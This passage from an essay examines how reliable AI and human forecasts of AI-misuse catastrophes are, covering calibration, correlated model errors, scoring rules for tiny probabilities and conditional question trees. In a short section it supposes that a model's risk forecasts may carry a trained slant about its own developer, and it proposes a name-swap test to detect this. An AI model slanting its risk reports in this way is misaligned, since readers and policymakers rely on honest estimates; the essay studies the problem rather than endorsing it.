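Subtracting the AI rows from the any-cause rows gives a rough probability for all other causes, such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. By 2050 it is 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. The two groups' forecasts therefore differ mainly on AI, where the models' are three times as high.

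The models' forecasts also differ. Opus 5 gave a 1.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The other two forecasts are the middle two, so their average must equal the median of 6%. The mean of all four is about 5.3%, so the choice between median and mean hardly matters here.

None of these figures isolates misuse. AIRO has separate forecasts for human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend), but they are on its dashboard rather than in the launch post. Its epidemic forecast uses a different threshold from the institute's 2025 panel on biological risk. The panel forecast epidemics with 100,000 deaths, while AIRO also counts equivalent illness and economic damage, treating $220 billion of damage as equal to 100,000 deaths. An epidemic could easily do that much damage while killing far fewer people, so AIRO's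 figure should be higher than the panel's even if the models and the biologists agree.

AIRO's incident forecasts are also cumulative, so many smaller cybercrimes can add up to as much as one catastrophic attack. If the losses reported to the FBI rise steadily from $21 billion in 2025 to the $46 billion that LEAP's median expert expects in 2031 with slow AI progress, they will total about $214 billion from 2026 to 2031. How much of that would count toward an AI-related threshold depends on which crimes are classed as AI-related.

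### How accurate AI forecasters are on ordinary questions

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, draws half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above them on the market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that the institute says is getting less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although discussion and revision are a large part of their method. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and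 so has an interest in the result, but its objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, so Metaculus's separate contest between bots and its ten professional forecasters is a harder test. Its score for each yes-or-no question is

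100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

In the second quarter of 2025, the top ten bots averaged −20, meaning the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average was −0.26 by summer 2026, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

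The best AI systems appear to be about as good as excellent human forecasters at questions that resolve within a few months. Karkar and Chopra (2025) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that models' forecasting ability varies a great deal with the subject and wording of the question, so this skill may not carry over to forecasting mass-casualty attacks. Forecasting contests also include few rare events. In Metaculus's spring tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved "yes".

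The scores also would not reveal a bot that exaggerates small risks. If the true probability of an event is 0.3% and a bot gives 1.5%, the bot scores only 1.2 points lower than an accurate professional if the event doesn't happen. That gap is smaller than the margin of error in the spring comparison, which was plus or minus 3.6 points on 99 questions.

### Calibration near zero

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The probabilities that language models state are often overconfident, meaning too close to 0% or 100%, according to studies cited in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026). Developers usually respond by averaging several forecasts and then recalibrating the result. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the probability to the logarithm of its odds, adjusts that and converts it back:

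adjusted log odds = a × stated log odds + b.

The developer chooses a and b to fit questions that have already settled. If a is below 1 and b is zero, every forecast moves towards 50%. The table shows the effect of two plausible values of a.

| Model's stated probability | Adjusted with a = 0.9 | Adjusted with a = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
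| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.06% |

The two versions are so close at 10% that it would take a large number of settled questions to choose between them, but at 0.3% one is almost double the other. A developer therefore can't use ordinary questions to work out how to correct the forecasts that matter here. AIRO's forecast of 0.01% for the next twelve months might need multiplying by two and a half, by six or not at all.

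Other features of these systems raise their forecasts for unlikely events. Metaculus's prompt asks for a percentage, and respondents to the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament gave far higher estimates of extinction when asked for percentages than when asked for odds. A developer who wants to win tournaments may also forbid forecasts below 1%, such as 0.3%, because one confident mistake can wipe out months of gains.

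Models do better when the quantity they are estimating is not tiny. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave panels of simulated experts, played by a language model, the success rates of various AI agents on hacking tests and asked them to estimate a missing rate. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. That is too large for estimating an event with a yearly probability of 0.3%, but good enough for one step of a longer calculation, such as the chance that an attacker who has got into a network can shut it down. An organiser could use models for steps with probabilities near the middle of the range, and human specialists for the rare ones.

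### Errors that the models share

AIRO's four models come from two companies, learned from much of the same text and search the same web. How much that weakens the median depends on how correlated their errors are. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation r, the average of n models has an error of

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

With independent errors (r = 0), four models halve the error. With r = 0.8, four models reduce it by only 8%, and a hundred would reduce it by about 10%. (Nobody has measured r for catastrophic risks, and nobody can while there are no outcomes to compare.)

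The tournament bots were less varied than they appeared. Metaculus surveyed their makers after the spring contest, and the ten best-placed outside respondents had all used some version of GPT-5.2 or later, nine of them GPT-5.4. Adding more bots also didn't help. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten, because most of the extra bots were weaker.

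The two AI systems gave similar forecasts on the common cold, 7% and 8.8%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the systems probably share some mistakes. The human superforecaster's 5% to 10% adds more evidence than a third AI system's forecast would have. AIRO could improve its forecasts by limiting each company to one model. The other two places would then go to models with slightly lower scores, but their mistakes would probably overlap less.

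### Copying published human forecasts

When the managers of ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the market price for each question, its forecasts mostly stayed close to that price. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes their finding that the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its median distance from the price across all 122 was half a percentage point.

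In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much credit forecasters earn by copying the market price. On ForecastBench's scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The best entrants therefore seem to improve on the price, though neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for testing 527 entries at once.

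Catastrophes usually have no good market price for a model to copy, but some have well-known estimates. A model that searches the web for the risk of a human-caused epidemic will soon find the biosecurity experts' estimate of 0.3% a year, so an answer near 0.3% would not be independent confirmation of it. AIRO's forecasts of AI catastrophe are at least not copies of LEAP's, since they are three times as high for 2050. An organiser could run each question twice, once with the best-known forecasts blocked from the search results, and publish the difference, though the model may still have learned those forecasts in training.

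Human forecasters also copy from AI models, because they now use AI for much of their research. A human panel that meets in 2027 may partly be repeating AIRO.

A model that reads the open web can also pick up false information that someone has planted. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) suggests limiting searches to vetted sources, although the model would then get some information later. That delay seems minor for a weekly dashboard on slow-moving risks.

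### Conditional questions

AI models have been notably worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. After talking to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the institute had tested this about a year earlier and that the models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The staff expected gradual improvement, thought models were still behind top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test.

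This is a problem for AIRO, which relies on conditional forecasts to show how risk changes with AI capability. Each model forecasts the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch index in six months, then forecasts the risks assuming the score is higher or lower than expected. In September the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

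Some of these answers can be checked immediately. A score is equally likely to fall above or below a model's own median, so if the model puts the risk at 1.42 times its unconditional forecast for all scores above the median, it must put the risk at 0.58 times that forecast for scores below to be consistent. When the score is known in March 2027, the organisers could give it to the September models along with the latest news, ask for the 2030 forecast again, and see whether it has moved as far as the conditional forecast implied. The human panels on biological risk seem to have failed a test of this kind after a model matched the top virologists.

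Asking a model to adopt an assumption about AI progress is less promising. Institute staff told Astral Codex Ten that a model prompted to assume very fast progress gives higher numbers for every AI question without working out the consequences. Separately, even a perfect conditional forecast would not show what a policy causes.

### Models forecasting the risk from models

Forecasters of all kinds have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI did so within months. Astral Codex Ten gives two possible explanations. Forecasters may have made a single large mistake about 2022 to 2026 that affected many questions, and they need not repeat it. Or the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly may work badly for AI. In the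 second case, AI forecasters' estimates of misuse are probably too low, because what attackers can do depends on the capabilities of the models available to them.

A model's answer may also reflect how its developer trained it to talk about AI. Opus 5's forecast for 2050 is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and the gap could come from differences in evidence, reasoning or training. Comparing the rationales might help, but a model can write a sensible rationale for a number it reached in some other way. AIRO's forecasts don't look like an attempt to play down the danger, since they are higher than the human experts'. Still, the outcome can't reveal a slight bias in a forecast for 2050, so organisers have to look for it directly. They could ask each model about an attack that uses its own developer's model, then change only the developer's name and see whether the probability changes.

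### What cheap repetition makes possible

At $8 each, a thousand forecasts cost $8,000, less than a single question can cost from human superforecasters. An organiser can therefore run experiments that no human panel would sit through, such as asking the same question fifty times to measure the noise, putting it in odds and in percentages, or moving the deadline by a month. The noise may be considerable. The launch post gave 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and less than two weeks later Harford quoted AIRO's figure as less than 5%. If both reports are correct, a forecast covering 24 years fell by more than a sixth in that time.

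Readers can check AIRO's published numbers by calculating the yearly risk that the models' forecasts imply for each period. To do this, they can subtract each forecast from the one with the next deadline and divide by the number of years between the two deadlines.

| Period | Yearly risk of AI catastrophe | Yearly risk from other causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
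| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.13% | 0.08% |

The AI column makes some sense if the danger grows with AI's abilities and then falls as people learn to control it. The other column is odd because it implies that the risk from war, natural pandemics and similar causes rises sixfold after September 2027 and then halves in 2031. Part of the rise may be real, because a pandemic that starts next summer could not kill 800 million people by September, and because a war over AI might count as a war and not as an AI catastrophe. The figures are also differences between medians, which need not add up exactly. But more likely, the models assign almost no probability to any disaster with a near deadline and a standard small probability to one a few years away.

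An organiser can show the models this table, ask them to explain or revise it, and repeat the exercise across thresholds and types of attack. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that AI agents still sometimes misapply the rules of probability, so the exercise should catch real mistakes. But the exercise can't show which of two consistent sets of answers is more accurate. If a model doubled every yearly risk in the table, the new figures would be just as consistent.

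## Telling very small probabilities apart

Outcomes normally show which of two consistent sets of forecasts is better, but with catastrophes they arrive too slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and another puts it at 1.5%. In the 2025 biorisk study, the median expert gave the first figure as a baseline and the second on the assumption that AI matches a top team of virologists. The second forecaster thinks the danger is five times as great, yet both expect next year to pass without such an epidemic, and both will probably be right.

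### What a quiet year is worth

The first forecaster gave a 99.7% chance to a year without an epidemic, and the second gave it 98.5%. If no epidemic occurs, the evidence favours the first by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would then give the first a 50.3% chance of being right, rising to 53% after ten years without an epidemic.

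An epidemic would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 0.015/0.003, or 5. It would cancel about 133 quiet years.

Evidence from separate years multiplies, so its logarithms add up. If the true risk is 0.3%, the first forecaster gains ln 1.012 = 0.0121 in a quiet year and loses ln 5 = 1.609 in a year with an epidemic. The average gain per year is

0.997 × 0.0121 − 0.003 × 1.609 = 0.0072.

Statisticians call this average the relative entropy between the two forecasts. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so reaching evidence of 20 to 1 would take about 410 years on average. If the true risk is 1.5%, the logarithm of the evidence for the second forecaster grows by an average of 0.015 × 1.609 − 0.985 × 0.0121 = 0.0122 a year, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 245 years.

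Two epidemics within the first ten years would favor the higher figure by about 23 to 1, but they would kill more than 200,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same for centuries, but the risk of AI misuse will change, so a forecast for 2028 can be tested only against what happens that year.

The time needed to tell two probabilities apart depends on how small they are as well as on the ratio between them. Telling 3% from 15% would take about 38 years if the lower figure were true, and telling 0.03% from 0.15% would take over 4,000. Market prices don't avoid this wait, because the interest traders lose while their money is tied up can by itself move prices by more than the gap between 0.3% and 1.5%.

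### How scoring rules treat forecasts near zero

| Rule and outcome | Score for 0.3% | Score for 1.5% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier, no epidemic (lower is better) | 0.000009 | 0.000225 | 0.0002 |
| Brier, epidemic | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.024 |
| Logarithmic, no epidemic (higher is better) | −0.003 | −0.015 | 0.012 |
| Logarithmic, epidemic | −5.81 | −4.20 | 1.61 |

If the true risk is 0.3%, a forecaster who says 1.5% loses an average of (0.015 − 0.003)² = 0.00014 Brier points a year. Someone who says 51.2% when the true probability is 50% loses the same amount, because this loss depends only on the distance between the two numbers. A forecaster who exaggerates a hundred rare risks by this much loses about as much as one who says 62% on a single question when the true probability is 50%, so the exaggeration would be hard to notice in a tournament that mixes rare events with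 elections.

The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for ignoring the danger altogether. If the true probability is 0.3%, a forecast of 0% scores on average only 0.000009 points worse than a forecast of 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that simple rules did well on the settled questions from its 2022 tournament, partly because many concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

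The logarithmic score responds to the ratio between the two probabilities. On average, it penalises a forecaster who says 1.5% when the right figure is 0.3% about 25 times as heavily as one who says 51.2% when the right figure is 50%. The penalty for saying 0% is unlimited if the event happens. Forecasters therefore have a much better reason to work out whether a risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

The logarithmic score does not tell the two forecasts apart any sooner than the Brier score does. Over many years, the forecast each rule favours depends only on how often epidemics occur. The Brier score favours 0.3% if they occur in fewer than 0.9% of years, and the logarithmic score favours it if they occur in fewer than 0.75%. Outside the narrow band between those two rates, both rules favour the same forecast, so a sponsor should choose the logarithmic score for its incentive and not expect it to find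 evidence that the Brier score misses.

### When the difference matters

A 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% risk means 1,500. Both figures are underestimates, because the forecasts cover epidemics that kill 100,000 people or more. Suppose a government will pay $10 million to prevent one death, which is close to what US agencies assume, and can buy a programme that halves the risk. The programme would save an average of 150 lives a year, worth $1.5 billion, if the lower forecast is right, and 750 lives, worth $7.5 billion, if the higher one is.

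Both forecasts imply that a $1 billion programme is worth buying and a $10 billion one is not, so the government needs to know which forecaster is right only if the price is in between. Before paying for a better forecast, a client should calculate the break-even probability, which is the programme's cost divided by the value of the deaths it would prevent if the epidemic were certain. For a $3 billion programme that is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is above one forecast and below the other.

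Some real decisions depend on which forecasters are used. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, converts forecasts from the 2022 tournament into yearly risks to assess whether faster science is worth the disasters it might enable. As Ezra Karger's interviewer pointed out, the results differ greatly depending on whether the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts are used. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that trying both is the most useful thing to do with such forecasts. If a conclusion holds at both 0.3% and 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter, but if it holds at only one, the analyst should be less confident in it.

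A more cautious policy is to act on the higher number whenever forecasters cannot tell two numbers apart. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) describes the argument that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, a society should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%. A commenter on the post objected that people often say 0.001% when they would say 0.000001% on reflection, but rarely the reverse, because they hardly ever think about events as unlikely as one in a hundred million. If so, the forecasts already err on the side of caution.

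### How people misjudge tiny probabilities

In daily life, people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but they tend to give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, as a panel does. Some respondents may also use numbers to express an attitude rather than an estimate. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who told an interviewer while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%.

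Rounding distorts forecasts more near zero than elsewhere: going from 0.3% to 1% more than triples a forecast, while going from 51.2% to 50% barely changes it. Rounding can also make a panel's median jump. If the two middle forecasts are 0.1% and 0.5%, the median is 0.3%, but if the second forecaster had rounded up to 1%, the median could have been 0.55%. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the 2022 results suggested that rounding had bunched the answers together, which would make the margin of error around the median look smaller.

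In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. They rounded 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters to coarser categories, such as the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts use for probability. The forecasts consistently became less accurate, including those far from zero. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which wanted to know whether numbers help in forecasting mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

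This is good evidence that forecasters can tell 2% from 10%, but much weaker evidence that they can tell 0.3% from 1.5%. The lowest of the seven official phrases, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5%, so 0.3% is below the scale. Friedman and colleagues list four common scales, and even on the finest, whole percentages, 0.3% rounds to 0%.

Splitting an event into parts can raise the total probability people assign to it. People asked for the chance that a death has natural causes typically give a lower figure than the sum of their answers for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. With rare events, the total can also rise because people are reluctant to enter very small numbers. Suppose a form asks about ten ways in which a human-caused epidemic could begin, and nobody is willing to enter less than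 0.1% for any of them. The total will be at least 1%, even if everyone would have said 0.3% for the epidemic as a whole.

Splitting an outcome into separate paths can also make people judge it less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examined experiments in which this happened after people learned the probability of each path, and found that a small subset of participants who gave extremely low answers had driven much of the original result. The direction of the effect may depend on who supplies the numbers. People who write down ten small probabilities tend to give too high a total, while some people who read ten small probabilities conclude that nothing will happen. An organiser should ask each panel member for the probability of the outcome and of each path, show them the sum of their path estimates, and let them change either the overall estimate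 or the path estimates.

### Formats, comparisons and training

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an older project in which the usual techniques worked poorly for a rare disease. The project needed thousands of probabilities about cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers first asked specialists to mark their answers on a line from 0 to 1, with 0.5 marked in the middle. The specialists found little on the line to guide them, and they tended to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to picture a hundred patients didn't work well either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Lotteries, in which a person compares betting on the event with betting on a draw with known odds, took too long and involved situations that the specialists found hard to imagine.

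In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, 912 college graduates gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100 on the ordinary form. The institute then gave people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. The "1 in X" scale avoids decimals, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the new form also added the examples.

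The second form changed both the scale and the list of examples, so the result can't show which change mattered. A follow-up hints that the examples did. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the least likely event that remained, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Those people seem to have wanted to give the lowest probability the form allowed. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed a cleaner test, in which some people would get percentages with rare examples, such as a lightning strike or a newborn becoming president, and others would get odds with only ordinary examples, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. Adding a third group that gets percentages with ordinary examples and a fourth that gets odds with rare ones would separate the effects of scale and examples.

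Until someone runs that test, an organiser who offers comparisons should include some that are far more likely and some that are far less likely than any plausible answer. Coin flips are convenient because people don't associate them with disaster. Six heads in a row has a probability of 1.6%, eight in a row 0.4% and eleven in a row 0.05%. A panel member who decides whether an epidemic next year is more or less likely than eight heads is therefore choosing between estimates such as 0.3% and 1.5%.

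Comparisons with personal risks are easy to get wrong. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* puts an American's yearly risk of dying from terrorism at 1 in 3.5 million. A 0.3% chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 27 million, and a 1.5% chance gives about 1 in 5 million. A panel member could therefore think such an epidemic is less dangerous to them than terrorism and still believe its probability is 1.5%.

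Testing whether a format makes answers more accurate, and not just smaller, requires events whose true probability is known. Karger suggests asking people in different formats how likely a falling fridge or a bolt of lightning is to kill someone, and seeing which format's answers come closest to the records. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. After a few hundred participants, some formats were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but Karger didn't say which and warned that the finding might not hold up.

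The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris also planned to test superforecasters in simulated worlds, where the researchers set the true probabilities, and to check whether the forecasters' very small probabilities contradict each other. A commenter suggested asking first for the order of magnitude (for example, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000) and then for a figure within that range. This seems sensible for telling apart 0.3% and 1.5%, which lie on opposite sides of 1 in 100, and would take almost no effort to try.

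Training improves ordinary forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over an untrained group, throughout a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments. However, Brier scores would barely change if training improved only forecasts of tiny probabilities. If the course had taught people to say 0.3% where they used to say 1.5%, their Brier score would have improved by only 0.00014 on each such question.

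### Extrapolating from smaller harms

Attacks that kill 50 people are more common than attacks that kill 100,000, so a forecaster can count the smaller ones and estimate how fast they thin out. A common assumption is that frequency falls as a power of size:

yearly number of events with at least s deaths = C × s^(−a).

The constant C sets how common such events are overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly they become rarer as the death toll rises. Going from 50 deaths to 100,000 multiplies the size by 2,000, so frequency falls by a factor of 2,000^a, which is about 45 if a is 0.5 and 2,000 if a is 1.

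For illustration, suppose that human-caused outbreaks with at least 50 deaths happen once every five years. The real rate is surely lower.

| Exponent | Fall in frequency from 50 to 100,000 deaths | Yearly chance of 100,000 deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.34 | 13-fold | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 45-fold | 0.45% |
| 0.55 | 65-fold | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2,000-fold | 0.01% |

The whole dispute between 0.3% and 1.5% comes down to whether the exponent is 0.55 or 0.34, which a forecaster can begin to judge from the sizes of smaller outbreaks. If the exponent is really a, each outbreak supplies average evidence against a rival value b of

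ln(a/b) + b/a − 1.

With a = 0.55 and b = 0.34 this is 0.10, so about 30 outbreaks would give 20 to 1 evidence. At the assumed rate that would still take 150 years, though this is much better than 410. To get an answer this decade, the forecaster has to count smaller incidents or a broader class of them, such as all terrorist attacks, and then argue that the class behaves the same way.

Rough data give a wide range of exponents. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists estimates that a pandemic like COVID-19 has a yearly chance of about 2% and one like the 1918 influenza about 1%. (It also gives a 66.8% chance of a COVID-like pandemic within 20 years, but that is the chance of avoiding one. The correct figure is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.) The 1918 pandemic killed about 50 million people. If COVID-19 killed 7 million, as governments reported, the exponent is about 0.35. If it killed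 20 million, as studies of excess deaths suggest, the exponent is about 0.76. Over a 2,000-fold increase in size, frequency falls about 15-fold with the first exponent and about 300-fold with the second. Both exponents are for natural pandemics rather than deliberate attacks.

A panel's answers also imply an exponent. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probability for an engineered pathogen fell fivefold between 1% and 10% of humanity killed, which implies an exponent of about 0.7. The biorisk experts' answers imply about 0.53. If a panel's exponent is far from the one in the historical record, the organiser can ask its members why. This check needs forecasts at several sizes, all measured in deaths (AIRO's thresholds also count illness and money). The tournament asked about catastrophes that kill 10% of people and ones that leave fewer than 5,000 alive, with nothing in between.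 A commenter on the post by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed adding questions about intermediate sizes.

The pattern could break for several reasons, some of which would make the estimated risk too low and others too high. A bomb kills people within a certain distance, so bombings that kill 50 people are a poor guide to the risk from a pathogen that spreads by itself. An attack with a contagious pathogen might either fail almost completely or kill millions, which would leave few mid-sized events to count and make the extrapolated risk too low. If half of the small outbreaks go unrecorded, the frequency seems to fall more slowly with size than it does, and large epidemics look too likely. Governments may also react to an outbreak that kills 500 people by taking measures that prevent one that kills 100,000.

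The most serious problem with forecasting AI misuse this way is that nearly all of the record predates capable models. If AI helps attackers of every kind equally, C rises and the exponent stays the same, so the forecaster can scale up the old curve. If it mostly helps people attempt attacks that used to require a state laboratory, large attacks become more common relative to small ones, and the old exponent makes the forecast for large attacks too low. Laboratory trials can give evidence of which is happening before the attack record does.

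### Pooling many rare events

If watching one question for 410 years would separate 0.3% from 1.5%, watching 410 independent questions for one year would do the same. However, this would test whether events to which a forecaster gives 0.3% happen about 0.3% of the time, rather than which forecaster is right about epidemics.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3% to each of 1,000 events, such as coups in stable countries, large earthquakes in named regions and sudden deaths of heads of government. If the forecaster is accurate, about three of the events should happen. If the true probability is 1.5%, about 15 should. An organiser who fails forecasters when eight or more events happen would fail an accurate forecaster about 1% of the time and pass one whose probabilities are five times too low about 2% of the time.

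AI models can answer enough questions to test very small probabilities, and their own small probabilities badly need testing. Two plausible recalibrations of an AI system turned a stated 0.3% into 0.5% and 1.0%, and ordinary questions could not show which was better. If 0.5% is right, about 1,900 rare-event questions would provide 20-to-1 evidence for it over 1.0%. Asking about ten kinds of event in each of 190 countries would be enough, and would cost about $15,000 at $8 per forecast.

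The events must be reasonably independent, though. A single war could cause coups, defaults and assassinations in a dozen countries, and the organiser would then count one surprise twelve times. The organiser also needs to fix the list of questions in advance. People tend to write questions about dangers already in the news, which happen more often than dangers picked at random, so a pool of such questions would make an accurate forecaster seem to underestimate the risks.

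Long-range forecasts have been pooled in this way at least once. *Long range subjective probability* analyses the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about rare political changes. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Skill at forecasting one kind of rare event doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting another, so a pool meant to test forecasts of misuse should contain many questions about hostile people who try something new.

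Even then, a good result would mainly show that a forecaster uses small numbers properly. A high score on earthquake questions may reward looking up how often earthquakes happen, and forecasters can't look up a rate for AI-assisted epidemics. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make a similar concession in their reply to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on extreme risks who had accused superforecasting of pretending to measure them. They write that the programme never aimed to measure such risks, because it set out to help intelligence analysts and needed questions that would settle quickly. The programme also tries to avoid false alarms, while Taleb would accept many of them to catch one systemic disaster.

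In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. If testing forecasters on a pool of rare events gave the same result, the organiser could drop the badly calibrated ones and still have forecasts of both 0.3% and 1.5%.

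## Testing forecasters on questions that are settled sooner

Questions about coups and earthquakes can show whether a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but they give little evidence of how well the forecaster predicts AI-assisted attacks. An organiser can instead ask questions about AI misuse that will be settled within months, such as whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Before a question is settled, each forecaster predicts the result and states how much each possible result would change their long-run forecast. The organiser can then check how well they predicted the result and whether they change their long-run forecast by as much as they said they would.

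### Fixing the update in advance

Suppose a forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. They think a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing this year, and they would raise their forecast to 1.5% if it did. These numbers also determine what they should say if the sign doesn't appear, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 0.3%:

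0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × x = 0.3%, which gives x = 0.17%.

A forecaster who would stay at 0.3% after a year without the sign has contradicted themselves. Writing down both numbers in advance exposes the mistake and makes an awkward result harder to explain away later.

One measure of a warning sign's usefulness is how much a forecaster expects the logarithmic score of their epidemic forecast to improve once they know whether the sign has appeared. The table gives this expected improvement for three hypothetical signs, as a percentage of the improvement the forecaster would expect from learning whether the epidemic will happen.

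| Chance that the sign appears | Risk if it appears | Risk if it does not | Value of watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.17% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.28% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Watching for the sign that would raise the risk to 20% is worth less than half as much as watching for the one that would raise it to 1.5%, because the first sign is so unlikely.

To choose between two forecasters, an organiser needs a question on which they disagree. Say a worried forecaster gives a 60% chance that a trial will show a large effect of AI, and a calm one gives 20%. A large effect would favour the worried forecaster by 3 to 1, and a small one would favour the calm forecaster by 2 to 1. By contrast, a year without an epidemic favours an annual forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only 1.012 to 1. But the trial bears on their epidemic forecasts only to the extent that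 those forecasts depend on how much AI can help beginners.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a way to find questions that are settled sooner. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would shift that estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The answers form a tree, with one branch where an event happens and another where it doesn't. Each branch has its own probability of extinction, and further events can split it again.

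McCaslin and colleagues turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and said how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The study compared 13 of its interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten popular questions. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The top score, 6.3%, went to a question about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. People on those platforms mostly choose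 questions that interest them for their own sake, so there was little reason to expect those questions to be good warning signs.

Even a score of 6.3% leaves most of the uncertainty, and a question settled by mass deaths gives a poor warning. The study was also small, with only eight people making difficult forecasts very quickly. Because the experts were all highly worried and the superforecasters were all fairly sceptical, McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two groups differed because of their views on AI or their skill and training. They found the process laborious and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

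A question tree about AI-assisted epidemics could start with whether AI models give beginners the skills of a trained laboratory worker, which was tested in 2025.

### A trial with 153 beginners

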